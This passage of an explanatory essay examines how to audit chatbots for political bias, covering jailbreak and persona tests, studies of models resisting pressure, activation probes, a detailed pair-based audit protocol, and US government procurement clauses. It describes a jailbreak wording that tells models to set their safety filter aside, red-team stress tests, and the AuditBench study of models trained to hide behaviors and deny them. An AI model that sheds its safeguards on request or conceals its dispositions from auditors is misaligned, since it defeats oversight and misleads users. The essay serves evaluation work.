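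Jailbreak tests also need a control, and a question with no political content is the natural choice. In one of their wordings, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise and set their safety filter aside. This moved the social score toward the authoritarian end by 0.59 to 3.12 points in all 12 model versions they tested in chat. An auditor might take that shift as evidence of a hidden authoritarian disposition.

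But the wording also raised the models' agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), compared with 1.32 for a statement about racial superiority and 1.22 for one about the efficiency of one-party states. The simplest explanation is that the models became more inclined to agree with any statement. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, agreement is the right-wing answer to 25 of the test's social statements and the left-wing answer to only 10, so a model that agreed more often would score as more authoritarian without any change in its politics.

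This is the clearest sign in these studies of a jailbreak-like prompt acting as a mimic. It is only suggestive, because Debevc and colleagues chose the three statements after seeing which changed most and didn't adjust the figures for other differences between the prompts.

### Resisting a push

Compliance is weak evidence of a disposition because models comply with both liberal and conservative prompts. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five small open models summarize 100 videos of debates in Congress. Some prompts were neutral, and others used loaded liberal or conservative language. A larger model graded the summaries for neutrality from 1 to 5. Llama 3 8B averaged 4.66 with neutral prompts, 1.11 with liberal ones and 1.29 with conservative ones. A version with 70 billion parameters scored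 4.40, 1.30 and 2.00.

Both Llama models did slightly worse with the liberal prompts. That could mean the models leaned left, the liberal phrases were stronger or the grader was more sensitive to them. The loaded prompts also made the summaries less accurate. The smaller model's score for sticking to the facts in the transcript fell from 4.87 to about 1.9 with prompts slanted in either direction.

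An auditor might learn more from a model that holds its position under pressure. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) tested this by making older models debate themselves. A model first rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10. Two more copies of it then argued for and against the statement, and the first copy read the debate and gave a new rating. In some debates, the copy defending the original view argued badly on purpose, so the first copy read a strong case against its own position. Some statements were ones on which a model had no reason to hold a view, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles, and these showed how easily each model would give way.

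The Qwen models changed their ratings least and GPT-4 changed moderately, while the Llama and Mistral models changed more. Rennard and colleagues interpret small changes as a sign of entrenched bias and large ones as a sign of less bias. But one of the Llama models was among the most consistently progressive before the debates, so a model can lean strongly and still change its ratings substantially.

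Resistance can also have causes other than a disposition. A model may ignore the debate because it handles long prompts poorly, or keep its rating because its original answer was correct. With Panchagnula and colleagues' jailbreak, one model's first drafts averaged 1.00 for neutrality, while Phi-4-mini's averaged 3.95, up from 3.64 with a neutral prompt. Phi-4-mini may have had a firm disposition toward neutrality, or it may have been too weak a model to follow the jailbreak.

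Debevc and colleagues found more specific resistance in their models, which had trouble playing the authoritarian left. Excluding the smallest model, which answered more or less at random, 74 percent of the answers on economic statements pointed left, as the persona required. On social statements, only 48 percent pointed in the authoritarian direction, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. The models hardly ever refused to answer.

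The libertarian answers that Gemma 3 27B gave as an authoritarian leftist may not reveal a libertarian disposition. When it played the authoritarian right, it gave authoritarian answers to 81 percent of the social statements, so it did not avoid such answers in general. As an authoritarian leftist, it rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The test counts that as a libertarian answer, though plenty of authoritarian socialists would have said the same. The model may have played the part well, and the questionnaire may have misclassified its answer.

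The centrist persona gives better evidence. When Gemma 3 27B played a centrist, its answers became milder but mostly stayed on the same side. The share of economic statements on which it strongly agreed or strongly disagreed fell from 61 to 21 percent, but the share of answers pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 percent. On social statements, the share of answers pointing in the libertarian direction hardly changed. Either the instruction to play a centrist did not remove the model's lean, or the centrist it portrayed was to the left of the test's zero point. Either would matter to a user who asked for a centrist view.

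Törnberg and Schimmel's results are evidence against treating resistance as the mark of a disposition. They expected a model with firm left-wing views to resist a conservative asker, but the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). They interpret this as the models accommodating the asker. With only six models, a correlation of that size falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could also arise partly because the models all ended up in about the same place with a conservative asker. Those that started further left would then have had to move further, whatever the reason for their starting point.

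### Models with a known lean

The best way to check any of these methods is to try it on a model whose politics the auditor already knows. Rozado included two such models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had received further training on politically skewed text. He compared models' language with that of members of Congress, classified the models' policy recommendations, measured how warmly they wrote about public figures, and gave the models three political orientation tests. All four methods placed LeftwingGPT on the left and RightwingGPT on the right.

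This supports using ordinary tests to detect a large lean. It is weaker evidence that they can detect a small one, because these two models were more extreme than any other he tested. The results also exposed a possible flaw in one method. RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican than Democratic phrases, while LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that the phrases Democrats favor, such as "health insurance," may be more common in everyday English. If so, a neutral model would appear to lean left on that measure. An auditor could discover such an error only by testing two models with known leans, one on each side.

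None of Rozado's four methods is a jailbreak, and there seems to be no well-known study that jailbreaks models tuned to the left or right to see whether their politics can be recovered. Such a study would need three versions of a model, one tuned left, one tuned right and one with no political tuning, all trained to refuse political questions. The three versions should give different answers if the jailbreak reveals each one's disposition, but would give similar answers if it only makes them imitate a persona.

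In the closest study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behavior and not to admit it when asked. Two of the 14 behaviors are political: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and skepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about what it was hiding.

With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. Techniques that take a model out of its normal chat role made no difference at first, but success rose to between 52 and 58 percent when a second AI helped by using them with many varied prompts. On one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the skepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with two of the assisted techniques. Unusual prompting can therefore reveal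 a disposition that a model hides in ordinary chat. On the models that the researchers had made hardest to audit, however, no technique beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

Another technique created mimics. It altered the models' activations to make them more honest, but the models often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Although this technique isn't a prompt, it failed in the way critics of jailbreaks worry about. Every model in the collection also had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the same methods would find a political lean in a model without one.

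### Looking inside the model

If a chatbot's answers can't show whether a political slant comes from the model or the prompt, the model's internal workings might. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein had three open models write from the perspectives of American lawmakers. They recorded the activations of the attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, and looked for heads whose activations predicted each lawmaker's score on a standard liberal-to-conservative scale based on votes in Congress.

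Some heads, mostly in the models' middle layers, predicted the scores well. Without further training, the same predictors also tracked the slant of news outlets when the models wrote in those outlets' styles. Adjusting those heads made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative, so the heads influence what a model writes.

This shows that models have an internal left-to-right scale, but not that they hold a position on it. A political scientist who can imitate any senator also knows where each one stands, but that doesn't reveal how she votes. Kim and colleagues built their predictors from characters the models were told to play, so a reading taken during a jailbreak might only confirm that the model is playing a conservative.

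Readings taken without a persona would be more useful. An auditor could compare them with readings from mirrored and placebo personas, and use a measure like the one in *The Assistant Axis* to check whether the Assistant or another character was writing. If a jailbreak changed the political reading while the model stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, the case that it had revealed an existing lean would be stronger than if the model had moved away from that end. Auditors would first have to show that the method works on models with a known lean. They would also need access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

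## What a credible audit would require

A credible audit sets out how it will interpret a chatbot's answers before collecting them. Many disputed audits decided afterward what the answers showed. For example, an auditor might test whether a chatbot gives equal help to people who argue for more or less immigration, and to people who argue for higher or lower taxes.

### Choosing the claim and the product

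The auditor first decides what she is claiming. She wants to know what help people normally get, so she is testing the chatbot's default behavior, not what somebody can make it write or whether the model has a political disposition.

She then specifies the product she is testing by recording the model's name and version, the app and subscription plan, the dates, her location, and whether web search and memory are on. She can't read the system prompt in a consumer app, but she can leave it in place by testing the app itself and adding no instructions of her own. If a company uses the model through its own software, its auditor should test that software instead.

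She turns memory off, so the results apply to a user the chatbot knows nothing about. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a single version of a prompt reveals little about how a model will treat people whose politics it can infer, and that auditors should record how its responses vary across realistic users. She therefore plans to repeat part of the audit with users who mention their party.

An auditor may also wonder whether to identify herself as one. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed the share of answers closer to Democrats' by at most 5 percentage points, compared with no introduction. But the study used multiple-choice questions, which models already tended to attribute to researchers. A request for a letter looks like ordinary use, so announcing an audit could change the reply more.

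### Writing fair pairs

Immigration and taxes are too broad to be single topics. An auditor needs about 100 narrower ones, such as visas for skilled workers, asylum claims, the estate tax and the corporate tax rate. The choice of topics can decide the result, because a chatbot might help both sides equally on visas but favor one side on asylum.

The best source of prompts is what people really ask chatbots. Developers have those records, but an outside auditor has to recruit volunteers who will share their conversations, or adapt public posts, as Stray and colleagues did with Reddit. The auditor can fill the gaps with questions about bills and ballot measures, taking equal numbers from each party.

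She writes nine kinds of request for every topic, including a letter to a legislator, a short speech and notes for a debate. She leaves out questions about what research shows because including them could reward false balance.

The auditor pairs each request with a matching one from the other political side. This is hard because reversing the wording can produce a request that side wouldn't make. If the original is "Help me argue for taxing the rich more," few opponents of a tax increase would ask for help arguing "for taxing the rich less." They might ask for help arguing that people should keep more of what they earn. People from both parties check that their own side's request is one they would make, and rate how heated and how difficult both requests are. The auditor rewrites or drops the pairs that these reviewers find unequal.

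### How many pairs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap she wants to detect and on how often the two replies in a pair differ in quality. She decides that a net gap of 5 percentage points would matter. In a small pilot, 11 percent of pairs are uneven, so a 5-point gap would mean that 8 percent favor one side and 3 percent the other. If u is the share of uneven pairs and d is the gap, the number of independent pairs she needs is

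n = [1.96√u + 0.84√(u − d²)]² / d² = (0.650 + 0.275)² / 0.0025 ≈ 343

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, which means the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

Her pairs aren't independent, however. A chatbot that writes a weak letter against the estate tax will probably write a weak speech against it too. If m is the number of pairs per topic and ρ is the correlation between results on the same topic, she has to multiply the sample by

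1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6

That raises the number of pairs from 343 to about 890, or 99 topics with nine pairs each. She rounds up to 100 topics and 900 pairs. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that she should check against the pilot.

Adding topics helps much more than adding requests about the same topics. With three pairs per topic, she would need 160 topics but only 480 pairs. Even with unlimited requests on every topic, she would need at least 69 topics. If she had treated immigration and taxes as two topics and written 450 pairs on each, the multiplier would have been about 91, and her 900 pairs would have been equivalent to roughly ten independent ones.

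Smaller gaps take more pairs to detect. With 11 percent of pairs uneven, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 5,600 pairs. A chatbot with only 2 percent uneven pairs can't have a 5-point gap, so an audit of it would have to look for a smaller one. Detecting a 1-point gap in such a chatbot would take about 4,100 pairs.

### Running the requests and recording refusals

She sends every request in a new conversation and in random order, but keeps the two halves of a pair close together so that a product update is unlikely to fall between them. She runs each pair three times, which makes 5,400 replies, and averages the three verdicts. Repetition reduces the effect of chance on each pair, though it can't replace additional topics.

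To measure noise, she also sends a sample of the requests twice and has the grader compare the two replies to each. If the grader calls 6 percent of these pairs uneven, a good part of the 11 percent in her main test may be chance variation.

The auditor records a refusal as a result. If the chatbot writes the letter supporting more immigration but declines to write the one supporting less, the pair is uneven, whatever the reason for the refusal. *Poli-Bias* follows this rule and separates full refusals, partial refusals and replies that reject the premise. If the chatbot declines both requests, it has treated the two users equally but helped neither, so she reports the number of such pairs separately. Because her claim is about how the chatbot treats users, a refusal is not a missing answer, and she doesn't need worst-case bounds or a jailbreak to fill gaps.

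### Checking the graders

The grader judges which reply does its assigned job better. The auditor hides which chatbot wrote the replies, and shows the grader each pair in both orders because graders may favor the first reply. The auditor can't hide the political side, since a letter about immigration reveals it. *Poli-Bias* could replace country names with neutral labels, which had only a minor effect on the scores.

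A model that grades one kind of text accurately may be mediocre at grading another. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o scored the partisan slant of news segments. Its agreement with trained human annotators (weighted kappa of 0.87) was statistically indistinguishable from the annotators' agreement with one another (0.88). That comparison is a good standard because a model shouldn't be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves.

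*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared three model graders with human raters on 100 chatbot answers. The graders' average score had a correlation of only 0.63 with the average human rating. The researchers chose answers on which the graders disagreed most, so the figure probably understates how well the graders did overall. Still, the auditor can't assume that a grader that works on television news will work on her letters.

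Graders also differ in strictness. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several models to look for political bias in articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's competing encyclopedia. Every grader found more bias in Grokipedia, but they differed widely in how often they called an article neutral. If graders of chatbots differ in the same way, a score like "95 percent even-handed" depends partly on the grader. Strictness should have less effect on which side a chatbot appears to favor overall, unless the grader is stricter with one side.

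To check the grader, the auditor needs human raters from both parties. The sycophancy study used volunteers from the researchers' own lab, and agreement with them can't show that Democrats and Republicans would both accept the grades. She takes all the pairs the grader marked uneven and a similar number it marked even, since a random sample would contain few uneven ones. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate every pair without seeing the grader's grades. She then weights the two groups of pairs by their share of the full audit and calculates the gap separately for each party's raters.

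If the grader finds a 5-point gap in favor of the left, while Democratic raters find 3 points and Republican raters find 8, the auditor should report all three numbers. The parties disagree about the size of the gap but agree on its direction, which is much stronger evidence than the grader's figure alone. If Democrats had instead found a 2-point gap in favor of the right, the auditor would have no agreed direction to report, and averaging the two panels would hide their disagreement.

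### Reading the result

Before collecting any data, the auditor would register a dated plan in a public archive. The plan would specify the main comparison, how to treat refusals, which prompt pairs to exclude, and what to do if the model changes partway through. Without it, she could easily find a bias that isn't there. If she made 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair chatbot, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

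In the plan, she also states how large a gap she would still call equal treatment, because a small audit can miss a bias. Suppose 52 of the 900 pairs favor the left and 47 favor the right. The net gap is about 0.6 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval, after allowing for correlation within topics, runs from roughly −3 to +4. If she registered a limit of 5 points in either direction, the whole interval falls inside it, so she can say the chatbot treats the two sides equally within that limit. She couldn't say this after an audit with 90 pairs and the same percentages, because the interval would run from about −10 to +12.

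If 72 pairs favor the left and 27 the right, the gap is 5 points and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 8.5. The auditor has good evidence that the chatbot helps the left more, but a poor estimate of how much.

The auditor should also report immigration and taxes separately, since opposite gaps would cancel in the total. But each subject has only 450 pairs, so the audit has about an even chance of detecting a 5-point gap in either one. If the separate results matter as much as the total, she needs to double the sample.

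Finally, she publishes the prompts, the raw replies, the grader's instructions and every verdict. Anyone who distrusts the grader can then use another one on the same replies. This is especially useful because companies retire the models used as graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the original grader for Anthropic's own political test. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), Anthropic set November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for the version released in September 2025.

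### Where adversarial prompts belong

The auditor may also want to know how easily someone could turn the chatbot into a propaganda tool. She can test this with personas and jailbreaks, labeling it a stress test of what the model can be made to say and reporting the results separately.

Every adversarial prompt needs a mirrored version. An auditor who tells the chatbot to play a furious opponent of immigration should also tell it to play a furious supporter. The audit also needs two controls, one with a character who has no politics and one that asks the furious characters about a nonpolitical topic such as library opening hours. If the chatbot becomes abusive about library hours too, the prompt has produced general hostility, not just hostility about politics.

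A credible audit would report the number of attempts along with the successes, because one success in two attempts is a very different risk from one in 2,000. Suppose that in 50 attempts at each, the chatbot writes abuse of immigrants 12 times and abuse of immigration's opponents 30 times. Its safeguards against this attack are weaker for immigration's opponents, which a developer should fix. But the difference doesn't measure the model's own lean, because the persona used in one set of prompts may push harder for abuse than the persona used in the other.

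An audit should never average the results from ordinary and adversarial prompts together. If 900 ordinary pairs have a net gap of 1 point and 300 adversarial pairs have a gap of 25, the pooled figure is 7 points, which describes neither ordinary users nor attackers. Pooling could also understate the bias ordinary users see. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) tested six models for partisan associations and found that neutral, natural prompts produced bias at higher rates than adversarial ones. The rates could differ only slightly because all six models had bias rates above 91 percent, but the result is still a reason not to assume that adversarial prompts are a more sensitive version of ordinary ones.

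Publishing a working jailbreak would help the people the stress test is meant to guard against. An auditor can instead give the jailbreak prompts to the developer and to other auditors who need to check her results, and describe them publicly in general terms. She can still publish all the ordinary requests behind her main finding.

The table sets out what evidence each kind of claim would need.

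| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| By default, the chatbot helps one side more | Mirrored ordinary requests to the deployed product, with a confidence interval that excludes zero | Answers given under a jailbreak or persona |
| By default, it treats both sides equally | A confidence interval wholly inside a limit registered beforehand | A small audit that found no significant difference |
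| It refuses one side more often | Refusal rates for mirrored requests | The overall refusal rate |
| Somebody can make it write partisan abuse | One reproducible success, with the number of attempts | A slanted answer to an ordinary question |
| The model has a disposition to favor one side | The same direction across wordings, formats, tasks and users, using methods that work on models with a known lean | One quiz score or one persona |
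| The developer intended the slant | Training instructions, system prompts or internal records | Any test of outputs alone |

### What government buyers ask for

The last claim in the table matters for federal purchasing. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means, among other things, that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output, unless those judgments are "prompted by" the user or the user can readily see them.

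In December 2025, Vought issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these is a test of political bias, though the summary may include some test scores. An agency that wants more can request further evidence, including the methods and results of bias evaluations and information about the vendor's red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The memo's example of a bias evaluation is testing pairs of prompts on political topics.

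Prompt pairs and red teaming test different things, and the difference matters because of the order's "prompted by" exception. If a user tells a chatbot to play a partisan and it does, the user prompted the partisan judgment, so the output is very weak evidence of a violation. A jailbreak that asks for an opinion without specifying a side is harder to classify, because the user prompted the chatbot to take a side but didn't choose which one. Even if the exception doesn't cover that case, the order prohibits intentional encoding, and an output can't show intent. Red teaming is therefore better evidence of how well a vendor's safeguards hold up than of whether its product is neutral.

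The Department of Energy's May 2026 letter implementing Vought's memo contains a contract clause that prohibits a system from systematically favoring any party, ideology or viewpoint "in its default behavior" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and check each year that the system still complies. On request, they must describe their adversarial testing before deployment. If a contractor doesn't correct a violation, the department can withhold payment.

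This is fairly close to the auditor's protocol, but the clause is vague about who designs the tests. It calls the test suites "Contractor provided," "government approved" and "Government-defined." Contractors must supply, on request, summary results and documentation of their methods and outcomes, but the clause doesn't expressly require the raw replies, which anyone regrading the test would need.

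The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, took a different approach in a clause effective October 19, 2026. As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content," among other things, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

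The word "unsolicited" again suggests that the clause is about ordinary requests, since a user who jailbreaks a chatbot into a political rant has solicited one. By Zava's account, the clause also lets the government run its benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and requires contractors to make best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the deployed system is a strength because the results then include the effects of any system prompt or search tool.

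The clause doesn't settle what the assessments should count as ideological. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. In August, her group and others asked the GSA to remove the "unbiased AI principles" requirements, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) called ill-defined. Vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to those principles on request.

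The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that help officials choose what a vendor must disclose, request the documents and write the requirements into contracts. Officials can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. This approach relies on vendors' documentation, so how much officials learn about political bias depends on what evidence they request and how the vendor produced it.

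A separate Pentagon order called for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, to be used as a primary criterion for buying AI. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes the objection that this deadline was unrealistic for such a difficult problem. The protocol above suggests why, since software can send 5,400 requests quickly, but finding representative topics and getting both parties to accept the pairs takes much longer.

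Merve Hickok, who has advised Congress on AI procurement, objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that White House memo M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier memo required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, she writes, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Vendors can optimize their models for popular benchmarks, and user complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in dismissing them.

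She is right that a vendor's score shouldn't be enough. Developers' tests can still be useful when outsiders can repeat them, as they can with Anthropic's published prompts. The GSA clause, which came out six months after her article, partly addresses her criticism by letting the government run its own tests. But an administration has political interests too, and a vendor that depends on federal contracts has reason to please the officials in charge. An audit that uses raters from both parties and publishes the chatbot's replies would give the vendor, the agency and the public the same evidence.

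### Problems that remain

A careful audit can be out of date by the time it is published, because developers often change models and system prompts, sometimes without changing the product's name. The GSA clause is meant to give agencies time to react. Zava reports that before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer access to the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is minor. Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias, but the seven-day deadline starts only when they identify the change.

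Fifteen days is long enough to rerun existing pairs but not to write and review 900 new ones, so the auditor should prepare the pairs once and then test each new version of the chatbot with the same requests. She can compare the old and new versions pair by pair, and bring back the human raters for a sample of the replies. She should also keep the old replies, because a new grader has to score both versions before she can tell whether a change in scores comes from the chatbot or the grader.

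Reusing the pairs lets a developer who has seen them train a model on them. Keeping the pairs secret would help. The GSA's June 2026 draft let the government run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. But a vendor can't challenge a badly written test that it isn't allowed to see, and the public can't tell whether the pairs were fair.

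As a compromise, an auditor can publish half of the pairs immediately and hold back the other half for the next round, then publish those and write new ones. If a chatbot does much better on the published half than on the hidden half, its developer may have trained it on the published pairs. To prove later that she didn't choose the hidden pairs after seeing the results, the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of them beforehand, a short code that would change if she altered them. The hidden pairs still aren't entirely secret, because the developer receives every request she sends.

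Outsiders also lack data on how often people ask chatbots about each topic. An auditor can measure a gap on asylum and a gap on the estate tax, but without that data she can't calculate the gap that a typical user encounters. Conversations shared by volunteers may not be a good substitute, since volunteers may differ from other users. Until developers release counts of requests by topic, she should weight topics equally, say so, and show how the result changes under other plausible weights. The weights hardly matter if the gap favors the left on nearly every topic, but they could determine the overall result if it favors the left on immigration and the right on taxes.

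No amount of data will produce an agreed neutral point. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three model graders one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning answer and one balanced answer. On a scale where positive scores are left-leaning, the first two averaged 50.1 and −62.3, but the balanced answer averaged 15.5 instead of zero. Either that answer leaned left, or the graders placed the center further right than its writers did. We can't tell which from one answer of each kind.

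Mirrored pairs avoid part of this problem, but the auditor still needs to know where the center lies when a user asks for "a speech about the estate tax" without choosing a side. For such requests, she can count how often the chatbot argues for each position, compare it with other chatbots and with its earlier versions, and report how Democrats and Republicans each rate the speeches. From those numbers she can tell whether one chatbot is further left than another, or whether both parties see a lean in the same direction, but not how many of the speeches a neutral chatbot would have written for each side.
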